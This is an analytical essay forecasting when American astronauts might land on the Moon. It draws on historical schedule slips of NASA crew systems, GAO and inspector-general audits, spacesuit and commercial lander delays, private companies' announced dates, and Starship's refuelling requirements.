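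The upper stage for the same rocket is a similar case. Boeing was due to deliver the first one in March 2021, according to NASA OIG (2026), the agency's inspector general. When NASA stopped the work five years later, that part of the contract had doubled to almost $2 billion and the stage had no delivery date. NASA did not set a baseline for the enlarged rocket until December 2023, with a final design review due in January 2028, so the earlier years of delay were not counted against that baseline.

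NASA cancelled the enlarged rocket in May 2026. GAO will drop it from future totals, and an average of finished projects would also leave it out, so both figures make the record of large NASA projects look better than it is.

Two other large projects have no baseline against which to measure delays. NASA planned a meeting in October 2025 to set one for the new spacesuits, then postponed the meeting without choosing a new date. The Commercial Crew Program, under which SpaceX and Boeing developed capsules to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, follows special rules and never had a baseline.

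### Five systems built to carry people

Other American crew systems are a better guide for forecasting the lander. The table covers the five that NASA has developed since 2014. For the two commercial capsules, the original date comes from the companies' contracts and the milestone is certification, NASA's approval for regular flights with its astronauts. Development of the rocket and its ground systems ended with the uncrewed Artemis I flight, and Orion's ended with Artemis II.

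| System | Date of baseline or contract | Original date | Actual date | Slip in months | Actual time ÷ planned time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | September 2015 | April 2023 | April 2026 | 36 | 1.4 |
| SpaceX's crew capsule | September 2014 | April 2017 | November 2020 | 43 | 2.4 |
| Space Launch System | August 2014 | November 2018 | November 2022 | 48 | 1.9 |
| Ground systems for the rocket | September 2014 | November 2018 | November 2022 | 48 | 2.0 |
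| Boeing's crew capsule | September 2014 | August 2017 | None by July 2026 | At least 107 | At least 4.1 |

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the station in 2024, but thrusters failed, helium leaked, and NASA brought it home empty. Boeing now has to fly a cargo mission before the certification review. In July 2026 GAO listed the launch date as under review. Welborn (2026), in *NASA IG Suggests Boeing’s Starliner Will Now Be a Decade Late*, interpreted an inspector general's audit to mean that the delay would reach ten years.

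The median slip is 48 months, and further Starliner delays won't change it because Starliner's slip is already longer than that. The mean would have been 56 months if NASA had certified Starliner in July, and it rises by one month for every five months of further delay. Excluding Starliner until it is certified would lower the mean to 44 months, but would omit the longest slip.

Adding 48 months to the lander's baseline of February 2028 gives February 2032. A forecaster can also scale the delay to the length of the plan. NASA set the lander's baseline in December 2023, 50 months before the planned date. Multiplying 50 months by the median ratio in the table, 1.96 before rounding, gives 98 months, which again leads to February 2032. The match doesn't confirm the result, because the median ratio comes from the ground systems, which also had a 50-month plan and slipped by 48 months.

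The two methods differ more for the other systems. If the lander slipped by as many months as Orion, it would be ready in February 2031, but with Orion's ratio it would be ready in October 2029. Using the delay of SpaceX's own capsule, the lander would be ready in September 2031 by months and November 2033 by ratio. These five systems don't fit the ratio method's assumption that a longer plan leaves more room for things to go wrong. Orion had the longest plan and the shortest slip, while SpaceX's and Boeing's capsules had the shortest plans, and Boeing's has the longest slip.

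The five cases are also effectively four, because the rocket and its ground systems had the same original date and finished with the same launch. Counting them once lowers the median to about 45 months, and the lander would then be ready near the end of 2031. The lander is harder than any of the five, because none of them has to land on another world.

There is good reason to hope for an earlier date, because the baseline covers only SpaceX's lander and NASA will use whichever of its two landers is ready first. NASA did the same with the capsules. SpaceX's was three and a half years late, but NASA could start flying it without waiting for Boeing's. The first of two landers should on average be ready sooner than a typical one, though the gain is smaller if the same problem, such as a late spacesuit, delays both.

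### GAO's estimate for the lander

In November 2023, GAO reported that NASA planned to take 79 months to get the lander from project start to launch, while its major projects launched since 2010 had taken 92 months on average. NASA was then aiming to land in December 2025, but GAO wrote that the landing would likely take place in early 2027 if the lander took as long as the average project.

The 92-month estimate was closer than NASA's date but still too early. NASA now hopes to land in early 2028, about 106 months after the lander project began. A landing at the president's deadline, the end of that year, would come at 115 months. Most projects in the average carried no crew, and these easier projects had shorter schedules, so 92 months was probably too low for a crewed vehicle.

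According to GAO's report, NASA's major projects had used an average of 35% of their total time when they finished the preliminary design review. The lander finished that review in November 2022, after 42 months, or 53% of the time NASA had planned. If those 42 months were 35% of the total, the project would take 120 months and the lander would launch in May 2029. The average project had used 39% of its time when it got its baseline. The lander got its baseline after 55 months, which by the same arithmetic would mean a total of 141 months and a launch in early 2031.

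GAO did not publish either date, but both follow from its averages. They may be too late, because SpaceX builds and tests hardware earlier than most NASA contractors. By September 2023 it had assembled and tested hundreds of Starship engines, so it may have been further along at the design review than a typical project. Still, both dates put the landing after 2028, as does applying any of the slips in the table of crewed systems.

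### The inspector general's estimate for the spacesuits

NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* summarises a March 2026 audit. The inspector general examined the spacesuits the following month. NASA had hired Axiom Space and Collins Aerospace for the suits in May 2022, but Collins left the programme in 2024 because it could not meet its schedule. Axiom now has to supply the suits for both the Moon and the space station.

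NASA originally wanted a demonstration of the lunar suit after 3.4 years and of the station suit after 3.8, according to Ex Terra JSC's *NASA OIG*. The auditors compared this with recent spaceflight programmes, including the commercial cargo ships and crew capsules, Orion and the Space Launch System. These programmes took an average of 8.7 years from contract to first test flight. Counting 8.7 years from May 2022 gives early 2031, about three years after the planned landing. NASA expects to have retired the space station by then.

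NASA OIG's *Spacesuit Development Delays Could Impact Artemis Timeline and ISS Operations* puts both of Axiom's suits at least a year and a half behind the company's own schedule and gives late 2027 as its target.

SpaceNews' *Artemis spacesuit development risks further delays* reports that the inspector general's office meant 2031 as a more realistic timeline than the ones NASA and the companies had first agreed on. The office did not call the date a prediction, and that distinction is fair because the only fact about Axiom in the calculation is the date of its contract. News reports often left out the condition and wrote that the suits might not be ready until 2031.

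NASA disagreed with this pessimistic assessment. In a letter printed in the audit, Lori Glaze, who led exploration systems, wrote that the work was "advancing as planned" and was consistent with a landing by 2028. Isaacman said he was confident that astronauts landing in 2028 would wear Axiom's suits. He added that NASA was reviewing how it could ease burdensome requirements and where its specialists could help industry. A week before the audit's release, Axiom's chief executive, Jonathan Cirtain, said the company would test a suit in space in 2027 "one way or another", on the station or on a lander.

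NASA has since scaled back its plans for the suit on the lander. In June, officials told GAO that Artemis III would carry only a stand-in for the suit, to measure launch conditions. They planned to test a real suit at the space station at about the same time.

The weight that the 2031 date deserves depends on the comparison group. Capsules and rockets are much larger than a spacesuit, and Axiom started from a design NASA had worked on for years. The 8.7 years is also the mean of a small group that includes Orion, which NASA first ordered in 2006, and one slow programme can raise such a mean considerably. If five programmes took 4, 5, 6, 7 and 21 years, the mean would be 8.6, although four of them finished within seven.

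Other spacesuits would be a closer comparison, and their record is worse. Ex Terra JSC reports that NASA has tried four times since 2007 to develop a new suit, and that none of the attempts produced one that was ready to fly. The average of 8.7 years includes only programmes that reached a test flight. These four never did, so they make the outlook worse without changing the average.

Axiom's progress so far allows a rough check. In 2023 the plan was to start in September 2022, hold the critical design review, at which NASA approves the detailed design, in August 2024, and be ready for a flight test 14 months later. By July 2026 NASA expected that review in the fall of 2026, some 49 months after the start instead of 23. The target of late 2027 still leaves about 14 months for everything after the review, as though only the early work could run late. If the remaining steps stretch as much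 as the earlier ones did, they will take 30 months and the suit will be ready in spring 2029. (Part of the delay came from Axiom taking on the second suit, so this may be too harsh.)

The review has also become easier to pass. Axiom had planned to include a vacuum chamber test with a person inside the suit, but GAO reports that this test will now come later, during qualification. The company also plans to assemble the flight suits before it has fully tested the first complete suit. If testing then reveals a fault, Axiom might have to take the flight suits apart.

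Axiom's spacesuit doesn't fit the fixtures in the airlock of Blue Origin's lander, where astronauts would put it on, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Raises More Questions About Readiness for Human Lunar Landings*. One of the two companies has to change its design, so if SpaceX falls behind and NASA turns to Blue Origin, the switch could make extra work for one of them.

In the fall NASA took up the idea of a simpler suit that would be quicker to develop, as described in Aviation Week's *Axiom Space Expects Clarity On Sortie Suit For Early Artemis Missions*. In November SatNews' *NASA Scales Back Axiom Spacesuit Requirements to Protect 2028 Artemis Lunar Landing* (2026) reported that NASA had reduced its requirements to protect the landing date. This is probably the most effective response to the audit, because the 8.7-year average comes from programmes that had to deliver roughly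 what NASA had ordered. But it mostly helps the first landing. Crews at an outpost would make repeated trips outside over weeks or months, and they would still need a suit that meets all the original requirements.

### The joint confidence level as a forecast

NASA's own analysts also estimate the probability that a project will meet its date. They start by mapping all the remaining tasks and which ones have to wait for others. They give each task a range of possible durations and costs, and each known risk a probability and an effect. A computer then simulates the project thousands of times, drawing new values at random each time. The joint confidence level of a given date and budget is the share of runs that meet both.

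Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 simulation runs finish by June 2030 and 7,800 stay within $1 billion, but only 7,000 do both. The joint confidence level for that date and budget is 70%, while the probability of meeting the date alone is 80%. A later date or a bigger budget would raise the joint confidence level.

The result depends on which risks analysts list. They can include a late valve or a failed engine test, but they can hardly include a new president who changes the destination, or an unforeseen fault. NASA set the baselines of both the Space Launch System and Orion at 70% confidence, and both missed them by three years or more. If the two had been independent and the 70% accurate, the chance of both missing would have been 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The real chance was higher because they shared a budget and many of the same managers. Two cases prove little, but they give no reason to treat the lander's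 70% as a tested success rate.

The method seems to work better once most of the hardware exists. In September 2022 GAO found that NASA had never run such an analysis on the whole Artemis II schedule and recommended one, which NASA ran a year later. Officials told GAO that the results gave them a more realistic range of launch dates. They considered these results, along with the state of the hardware, when they moved the launch to April 2026, the month Artemis II flew.

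GAO asked NASA in December 2019 to estimate the full cost of the first landing mission, and by May 2026 NASA had not done so. Without that estimate, NASA can calculate a joint confidence level only for parts of the mission, such as the lander, and not for the landing as a whole.

### Whether repeated designs are faster

Research on large projects gives one reason to expect SpaceX to do better than NASA has in the past. Ansar and Flyvbjerg (2022), in *How to Solve Big Problems*, compared 203 space missions by NASA and SpaceX. They divide projects into one-off designs, such as the Space Shuttle, which try to reach a large goal in a single leap, and platforms, which start small and repeat the same design with gradual changes. They found that SpaceX's platform approach was ten times cheaper and twice as fast as NASA's one-off approach, and nearly eliminated cost overruns.

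The comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from repetition. Most of SpaceX's missions use the same rocket, the Falcon 9, often to launch satellites that others built. Many of NASA's missions are single probes with new instruments. Some of the difference therefore exists because NASA's work is harder, and SpaceX would not necessarily build a Mars probe in half the time. Ansar and Flyvbjerg would answer that NASA chooses to design so much from scratch. That is true of its rockets, but less true of a spacecraft that has to do something for the first time.

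Working fast does not guarantee finishing on time. SpaceX took 74 months from contract to certified capsule, against at least 142 for Boeing, so it was about twice as fast, much as the study would suggest. But SpaceX had promised the capsule in 31 months, so it was 43 months late. Other companies with fixed-price NASA contracts have also missed their dates. Deliveries by companies that build small robotic Moon landers ran at least 14 months late on average, according to Ex Terra JSC's *Auditors Flag Cost Overruns, Safety Gaps in NASA’s Moon Lander Programs*. A forecaster can therefore accept that SpaceX works faster than NASA and still add years to the date SpaceX announces.

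The crewed lander is partly a leap and partly a platform. SpaceX is adapting it from Starship, which it also builds for other purposes, and uses each test flight to improve the next vehicle. But the refuelling in orbit, the landing and the launch from the Moon are all new. The study dates from 2022, before Starship had flown on its booster, so it doesn't show how well the method works for a vehicle of that size.

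How often crews can fly should matter more after the first landing. By March 2026, a little over five years after certification, SpaceX had flown 12 crewed missions to the space station for NASA, or roughly one every five months. That is about the pace NASA wants for its Moon crews. This record suggests that most of the delay in a crewed programme comes before the vehicle works, and that short stays could follow fairly regularly after that. Besides a lander, though, each Moon flight needs the rocket and capsule that are to carry NASA's crews there, and their first two launches were almost three and a half years apart.

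## Dates announced by private companies

Companies are building both American crewed landers, so their record of keeping dates matters as much as NASA's. Their record is harder to measure because nobody keeps a list like GAO's for companies, and the public soon forgets a plan that a company quietly drops. A fair count has to start from the announcements and follow each one to its outcome.

### Ten announcements and what became of them

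The table contains ten plans whose first stated date was 2023 or earlier. Five are rockets. Ars Technica (2020) lists heavy rockets once due in 2020 or expected in 2021, and the table includes the four that American companies were developing. It also includes Falcon Heavy, which had flown shortly before. No similar list exists for passenger flights and lunar trips, so the other five are well-known plans that had a date and either customers or prize money. Choosing different plans would change the numbers. Each slip is measured from the end of the stated period.

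| Plan | Year stated | First stated date | Outcome | Slip in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Heavy (SpaceX), first flight | 2011 | 2013 | February 2018 | 4.1 |
| Vulcan (United Launch Alliance), first flight | 2014 | 2019 | January 2024 | 4.0 |
| New Glenn (Blue Origin), first flight | 2016 | 2020 | January 2025 | 4.0 |
| Starship (SpaceX), first orbital-class flight | 2019 | March 2020 | April 2023 | 3.1 |
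| OmegA (Northrop Grumman), first flight | 2018 | 2021 | Cancelled in September 2020 | – |
| Virgin Galactic, first commercial passenger flight | 2004 | 2007 | June 2023 | 15.5 |
| SpaceX, two tourists around the Moon | 2017 | 2018 | Dropped in February 2018 | – |
| dearMoon, artists around the Moon on Starship | 2018 | 2023 | Cancelled in June 2024 | – |
| Golden Spike, two people on the Moon | 2012 | 2020 | Company folded without building a lander | – |
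| Google Lunar X Prize, private robot lands and travels 500 metres | 2007 | 2012 | Ended in 2018 without a winner | – |
| *For comparison:* Ariane 6 (Europe), first flight | 2014 | 2020 | July 2024 | 3.5 |

SpaceX first gave a launch date for Falcon Heavy in an April 2011 press release, reprinted in SpaceRef's *SpaceX Announces Launch Date for the World's Most Powerful Rocket*. The rocket was to reach its Californian launch site by the end of 2012, "with liftoff to follow soon thereafter". Fortune (2018) reports that the date later moved to early 2016 and then several more times. Musk said that joining three rocket cores was much harder than he had expected. Falcon Heavy flew on 6 February 2018, the date he had announced ten days earlier. It took off from Florida without the promised system for feeding propellant from the side boosters to the centre core. Today's version can nevertheless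 lift more than SpaceX advertised in 2011.

Companies were still far too optimistic when their rockets seemed nearly finished. The Space Review's *New year, new (and overdue) rockets* (2022) lists four commercial rockets due in 2020, none of which had flown by the end of 2021. In December 2021 the head of Arianespace said Ariane 6 would not be delayed again because "we are now in the very last mile". It flew two and a half years later. Mark Peller of United Launch Alliance expected Vulcan to launch in mid-2022, and when asked whether it might slip to early 2023, he answered "Absolutely not 2023". It flew in January 2024. Blue Origin hoped to have New Glenn ready by the end of 2022 and needed two more years.

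All three rockets were more than two years from flight when their makers expected to be ready within about a year. The date for Artemis II held over a similar period, but its rocket and capsule had already flown. For a rocket that has never flown, only dates a few months ahead seem reliable. In December 2023, *New rockets set to launch in 2024* (Aubourg and Rabechault, 2023) gave a window of 15 June to 31 July for Ariane 6, which took off on 9 July.

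Via Satellite (2024) attributes the delays to the pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, technical problems and redesigns. Some rows also share a cause. Vulcan and New Glenn both waited for Blue Origin's BE-4 engine, and Astrobotic's first Moon lander then had to wait for Vulcan. The two rockets' delays are therefore weaker evidence than two unrelated delays would be.

Virgin Galactic's plan had the longest delay of any that succeeded. Richard Branson founded the company in 2004 to fly tourists to the edge of space, starting in 2007. An explosion during a ground test killed three workers in 2007, and a pilot died when the first spaceplane broke up in 2014. The first commercial flight, in June 2023, went up and straight back down, which takes far less energy than reaching orbit, let alone the Moon.

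None of the four lunar plans succeeded. SpaceX announced in 2017 that two paying customers would circle the Moon on Falcon Heavy in late 2018. According to SouthGATV's *Elon Musk sets bold goals. But has he delivered?*, the company then gave up certifying that rocket for people and moved the tourist flight to the vehicle now called Starship. The Japanese billionaire Yusaku Maezawa booked that flight for 2023, planning to take six to eight artists, but cancelled it in 2024. Golden Spike, led by NASA's former science chief Alan Stern, wanted to sell landings to governments for about $1.5 billion each.

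The Google Lunar X Prize offered $20 million to the first private team to land a robot on the Moon, drive it 500 metres and send back video by the end of 2012. The organisers extended the deadline several times, finally to March 2018, but no team launched in time. A private lander reached the surface in working order in February 2024, 11 years after the original deadline, but no private robot has yet driven 500 metres there.

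### Elon Musk's dates

The New York Times reviewed more than 69,000 of Musk's posts and public comments from 15 years and identified 602 business goals with deadlines, NDTV reports. He met 19% of them on time, and 35% came late or never. Another 33% could not be verified, and 13% were not yet due. Of the 54% that can be judged, he met about 35% on time.

SpaceX does better in this tally than Musk's businesses as a whole. The Daily Beast reports that it includes about 150 goals for the company. Of these, 32% were complete within a year of the target, and 19% were more than a year late or never happened. The remaining half presumably includes goals that were too vague or not yet due. According to FlowingData (2026), the count covers X posts and Tesla earnings calls. Musk often uses X to announce launches that are days away, as he did with Falcon Heavy. Such dates are much easier to keep than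 a date for a new spacecraft, especially with a year's allowance.

*How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, a smaller and stricter tally by Greenberg and M., found 43 predictions with deadlines that had passed. Seven of them (16%) came true on time, including two of the ten about SpaceX. Musk wrote in 2024 that he generally aims for the date he has a 50% chance of meeting. If all 43 predictions had that chance and were independent, the chance of seven or fewer coming true on time would be below one in 100,000. For the ten SpaceX predictions alone, the chance of two or fewer would be about one in 18, so they are much weaker evidence that he is overconfident.

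Greenberg and M. acknowledge that journalists may write more about his misses, which would make those misses easier to find. Many of the predictions also concern the same few projects, so the true odds are less extreme than one in 100,000. But in both tallies, his on-time rate is well below the half he says he aims for.

Musk's Mars dates have the worst record. New Space Economy (2026), an analysis compiled with an AI model, lists five: a capsule in 2018, uncrewed Starships in 2022, 2024 and 2026, and a crewed landing in 2024. None of these missions has flown. Between 2016 and 2024, the target for an uncrewed SpaceX craft moved from 2018 to 2026, a slip rate of about 1. If the target kept slipping at that rate, the craft would never launch. Part of the slip is due to orbital mechanics, because the planets line up for the trip only every 26 months and a small delay can postpone a launch by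 two years. In 2011, however, Musk said that reaching Mars would take ten years, or 15 to 20 at worst, and the longest of those estimates runs until 2031.

Musk has given fewer dates for the Moon than for Mars. He gave dates for the two tourist flights, and in July 2019 he told Time that an uncrewed Starship could land on the Moon within two years. None of the three has happened, but SpaceX still has to make the uncrewed landing because NASA requires it before putting astronauts in the lander. Musk's record on Mars dates is a poor guide to the lander's schedule, because no customer has hired SpaceX to fly to Mars by a particular year. The city on the Moon that he now promises is more like the Mars plans, since nobody has ordered it.

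### Whether ambitious dates speed up the work

Musk's defenders treat his dates as a management tool. Universe Magazine's *Chronicles of space promises* argues that he used them to pressure his staff and partners, and that without the unrealistic deadlines SpaceX's first Dragon capsule might have taken ten years. Nobody knows how long it would have taken with a relaxed schedule, but the capsule reached the International Space Station in May 2012, less than six years after NASA awarded the contract and more than two and a half years after the target date.

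Comparing SpaceX with other organisations gives the argument some support. New Space Economy calculates that new SpaceX vehicles and spacecraft took a median of 3.1 times as long as first announced, compared with 2.3 times for five comparable programmes elsewhere. But the median slip was 35 months at SpaceX and 60 months for the others. SpaceX promises much shorter schedules than the others and still takes less time to finish. These figures are rough; the slip given for Dragon is nine months longer than the dates beside it imply.

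The ten announcements show a smaller advantage. SpaceX's rockets flew three to four years later than announced, about as late as Vulcan and New Glenn. Falcon Heavy took just under seven years from announcement to first flight, while Vulcan, New Glenn and Ariane 6 each took more than eight. Starship first flew three and a half years after Musk's 2019 prediction, but he had presented an earlier design in 2016. SpaceX seems to be faster, but frequent test flights and plenty of money could explain that as well as the deadlines could.

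Another defence is that SpaceX, though late, eventually delivers things that other companies never do. Musk has conceded, "Sometimes I'm not on time". SpaceX first landed the booster of an orbital rocket in December 2015, and the next company to do so, Blue Origin, followed almost ten years later. Failure is normal among small rockets. *Small Launchers* (Kulu, 2025) tracks 216 designs, of which only 105 remain after excluding those that are cancelled, dormant or still concepts. Relativity Space raised more than $1.3 billion and gave up its first rocket after one partly failed flight. ABL raised over $500 million, lost the only rocket it tried to launch, and switched to missiles.

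This comparison makes SpaceX look somewhat better than it should, because many of the small rockets never had serious funding. The rockets from SpaceX's large competitors did eventually fly, except OmegA. SpaceX has also abandoned plans, including the tourist flight on Falcon Heavy and the capsule it meant to send to Mars in 2018.

A deadline can be useful without being accurate. A manager may set a date that has a 20% chance of being met because it makes people work harder, but an outsider should still put the chance at 20%. Musk tends to publish such difficult dates. NASA also worked to a deliberately difficult date during Apollo, but Kennedy had promised the public a later one.

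### NASA's robotic lunar deliveries

The best complete record of private Moon missions comes from NASA's Commercial Lunar Payload Services programme. Since 2019, NASA has paid companies a fixed price to carry instruments to the Moon on landers they design themselves. Every order has a launch date, and NASA's inspector general tracks the orders, including those that fail.

NASA OIG's *NASA's Commercial Lunar Payload Services Initiative* (2024) found an average delay of at least 14 months per order. NASA had allowed 30 months from contract to launch, but the average had grown to 44. The report attributes the original schedules to overly optimistic market research, so the companies were not solely to blame. NASA also changed landing sites and added tests after signing the contracts, and its changes caused about 82% of the $208 million in extra costs.

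The 14-month average was a low estimate because six of the eight orders had not launched when the auditors collected their data in February 2024. For those six, the auditors used the latest planned dates, all of which proved too early. The table updates the record to early December 2026.

| Company and mission | Launch date in the order | Outcome | Slip in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrobotic, Peregrine | September 2021 | Launched January 2024; could not attempt a landing | 28 |
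| Intuitive Machines, IM-1 | September 2021 | Launched February 2024; toppled on landing | 29 |
| Intuitive Machines, IM-2 | November 2022 | Launched February 2025; toppled on landing | 27 |
| Firefly, Blue Ghost 1 | September 2023 | Launched January 2025; landed upright | 16 |
| Astrobotic, Griffin-1 | November 2023 | Not launched | At least 37 |
| Intuitive Machines, IM-3 | April 2024 | Not launched | At least 32 |
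| Draper | March 2025 | Not launched | At least 21 |
| Firefly, Blue Ghost 2 | January 2026 | Not launched | At least 11 |
| Masten Space Systems | November 2022 | Bankrupt in 2022 | – |
| Orbit Beyond | Not given in the audit | Withdrew in 2019 | – |

The same eight orders are now delayed by an average of at least 25 months. The NASA inspector general's 2026 follow-up, *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon*, repeats the 14-month figure from the earlier audit and reports four launches from 11 orders.

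A delivery requires a successful landing as well as a launch. *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (Foust, 2026) counts one full success, Blue Ghost 1, among the four missions flown. IM-2 fell over and worked for less than a day afterwards. NASA expected some landers to fail when it began the programme, and chose cheap instruments for the first flights. A base would need a far more reliable supply line.

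At the start of 2026, NASA spoke of up to four robotic landings that year. By late October none of the landers had launched, and three had slipped to 2027. The fourth was Astrobotic's Griffin-1. Astrobotic's new owner, Voyager Technologies, still expected it to launch in late 2026, but a NASA official's slides listed the launch as no earlier than January 2027. In mid-November, *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (Jspace News, 2026) still gave late 2026 for Griffin-1 and listed four more commercial landers planned for 2027.

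In March NASA planned nine robotic landings for 2027 and ten for 2028. In October its science chief, Nicky Fox, mentioned only the ten in 2028 and called 2027 a year to "ramp up". Four landers have launched in the almost three years since January 2024, so ten in one year would be more than seven times the pace so far. These robotic landings make up most of the 21 landings in the first phase of the base plan. If they are delayed, astronauts could still land but would have less equipment to use.

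### Counting the plans that never happen

Five of the ten private plans in the first table were carried out, on average 6.1 years late. Adding 6.1 years to a new company's date would still be too optimistic, because that average leaves out the other five plans. The average would be the same if the table included 20 more failed lunar ventures.

Statisticians call an observation censored when they know only a lower limit for it. Griffin-1's delay is censored at 37 months, meaning it will be at least that long. Leaving out such cases makes the average delay too low, as leaving out Starliner would for NASA's crew systems. Treating them as if they finished today is better, but the average is still too low.

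The completion share avoids the problem by counting plans instead of averaging delays. For a chosen number of years *t*, it is

plans completed within *t* years of the stated date ÷ all plans announced

A cancelled plan counts in the denominator but never in the numerator, assuming nobody revives it. All ten plans have either happened or ended, so the shares are simple to calculate.

| Plans counted | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
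|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five that happened | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| All ten | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| The five rockets | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| The five passenger and lunar plans | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Of the completed plans, 80% were achieved within five years of the announced date. Including the plans that failed lowers that share to 40%. The median delay for the completed plans is four years, but the median for all ten falls between Virgin Galactic's 15.5 years and never.

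With so few cases, counting one differently can noticeably change the percentages. Starship missed the three-year mark by about three weeks, and including it would raise the three-year share for all ten from zero to 10%. Maezawa had also been a customer for the Falcon Heavy flight, so the two SpaceX trips could count as one plan, and the five-year share would then be four in nine.

Of the ten robotic lander orders, seven have a known result three years after their due dates. Four had launched by then, Griffin-1 had not, and two companies had dropped out, which puts the share launched within three years at 57%. The other three orders have not yet reached the three-year mark, so the final share could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

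The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a common method for data that include unfinished plans, counts each unfinished plan for as long as it has been running and then removes it from the calculation. When New Space Economy applied it to SpaceX, adding the overdue Mars targets to the completed hardware, the median ratio of actual to announced time rose only from 3.09 to 3.19. But the method assumes that a plan removed early has the same prospects as those that remain. A Mars landing with no customer and no firm date probably has worse prospects than a rocket with satellites waiting to launch on it, so the small change is weak evidence of how much abandoned plans affect the ratio.

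The 80% figure probably doesn't apply to every new launcher. SpaceQ's *Small launch vehicles survey 2022* reports 166 small rocket designs, of which 11, or about 7%, were operational. Many of the others were too new to have flown, so the eventual share will be higher, but Kulu's count of inactive designs makes it unlikely to come near 80%.

The plans that happened seem to differ from the rest in having a customer able to pay for years of delay. The US military and satellite operators wanted the heavy rockets. OmegA depended on a military launch contract, and Northrop Grumman cancelled the rocket a month after losing the competition for that contract in August 2020. The lunar tourist flights depended on one or two rich people, and Golden Spike depended on governments that never signed. The crewed landers that NASA is paying for are like the heavy rockets in this respect, while the lunar hotel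 advertised for 2032 is closer to Golden Spike.

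## What has flown and what remains to be tested

A forecaster can also start from which tests the hardware has passed and which remain. This inside view tends to give early dates, but it helps identify the next delay. As of early December 2026, the United States has a rocket and a capsule that have carried people around the Moon, but neither of its landers has gone beyond Earth orbit. China's lunar rocket, capsule and lander have yet to reach orbit in their present form, though its landing needs far fewer launches than an American one.

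### Orion and its rocket

Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. They tested Orion's life support on the way, GAO reports.

NASA also no longer needs an untried upper stage for the first landing. The 2027 docking test stays in low Earth orbit, so the Space Launch System can fly it without an upper stage. According to The Space Review's *Artemis 3 take shape*, NASA will save its last existing upper stage for Artemis IV and won't need the replacement until a later mission. Most of the remaining technical risk is in the landers.

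### Starship in 2026

SpaceX has flown Starship 15 times. The lander depends on the third version, which first flew on 22 May 2026. One of the booster's 33 engines shut down early during the climb, and others failed to run properly on the way back, according to Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026).

Starship first reached orbit on its 14th flight, on 28 September. Boyle (2026) reports in *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* that it completed nearly two orbits and released working Starlink satellites. Each stage lost an engine, and the flight was shorter than planned.

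SpaceX launched the 15th Starship flight on 13 November and called off a planned booster catch for safety reasons, according to Boyle (2026) in *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake*. The upper stage flew for 22.5 hours before the launch tower's arms caught it. Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026) calls this the first catch of the upper stage. SpaceX had caught boosters, all older versions, on three earlier flights.

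These flights are progress towards a working lander, because SpaceX can hardly afford to discard a rocket for every load of fuel. But no Starship has yet flown with a crew cabin or landed on the Moon. SpaceX has pumped propellant between tanks inside one vehicle, New Space Economy notes, but not from one vehicle to another.

### Why refuelling sets the date

Starship's upper stage uses most of its propellant to reach orbit. To go on to the Moon, it has to fill up again in space, in this order:

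1. SpaceX launches a depot, a Starship that stays in Earth orbit as a storage tank.
2. Tankers dock with the depot one after another and pump in liquid methane and liquid oxygen.
3. The lander launches, fills its tanks at the depot and waits there.
4. Orion launches with the crew and docks with the lander, which then pushes both of them to low lunar orbit.

NASA can't launch the crew until the third step is complete, so a problem with any tanker can delay the landing.

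Some of the propellant also boils off as sunlight warms the tanks, because methane stays liquid only at around −160°C and oxygen only at even lower temperatures. The depot has to vent the gas, so the longer SpaceX takes to fill it, the more tankers it needs.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. If each tanker delivers *m* tonnes, the tankers arrive *d* days apart and the depot loses *b* tonnes a day, then after *N* tankers it holds

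*N* × *m* − (*N* − 1) × *b* × *d*

Suppose the lander needs 1,000 tonnes, each tanker brings 100 and the depot loses two tonnes a day. (These are round numbers for illustration, not SpaceX's figures.)

| Days between tankers | Tankers needed | Time from first to last |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 50 days |
| 25 | 19 | 15 months |
| 50 | The depot never fills | – |

If a depot loses two tonnes a day and tankers arrive 50 days apart, each tanker only replaces what boiled off since the previous one. SpaceX's four flights of the third version were about 58 days apart on average, and the last two were 46 days apart. A well-insulated depot might lose much less, but even with no losses, ten tankers at 58-day intervals would take 17 months.

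SpaceX therefore has to launch several times as often as it does now. It is preparing pads in Florida and wants to reuse boosters quickly. A programme chart in *NASA’s Human Landing System*, a set of slides by Creech, the head of NASA's lander programme, still lists the first catch of a third-version booster, the first reuse of one and the first launch from Florida as future steps.

A long series of launches is also more likely to include a failure. If each tanker had a 5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 12 flights would be 46%. SpaceX could replace a lost tanker, so a failure wouldn't necessarily end the mission. But it would probably stop launching while it looked for the cause, and the propellant already in the depot would keep boiling off.

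Estimates of the number of tankers vary by a factor of two. Scientific American gives about a dozen and New Space Economy more than ten, while *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* gives 10 to 20. In June 2026 neither NASA nor SpaceX would say how many the revised mission needs. SpaceNews' *Revised Artemis lunar lander plans take shape* reports that Jessica Jensen of SpaceX said it would take fewer than before because the lander takes a more direct route to the Moon. Creech added that the lander no longer has to wait near the Moon for Orion. But it has to push Orion there, which takes extra propellant, so outsiders cannot easily check the saving.

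### Blue Origin's revised lander

Blue Moon MK2, Blue Origin's crewed lander, is 16 metres tall, compared with 52 for Starship. The MK2 burns liquid hydrogen, which boils at −253°C and is harder to store than methane. In the original design, a separate spacecraft called the transporter would collect hydrogen and oxygen in Earth orbit and carry them to the lander at the Moon.

Blue Origin has put the transporter aside and now plans to provide the push towards the Moon with transfer stages based on its smaller cargo lander, Blue Moon MK1. Creech told SpaceNews that this removed some of the company's biggest technical risks and gave it a chance to fly before the end of the decade, when it was due to make the third landing. Astronomy's *NASA shares new details on Artemis 3 pre-lunar landing mission* describes both landers as needing a depot in orbit, which fits the old design better than the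 new one. It is unclear how much refuelling the new design needs, but it seems to depend less on a rapid series of tankers than Starship does.

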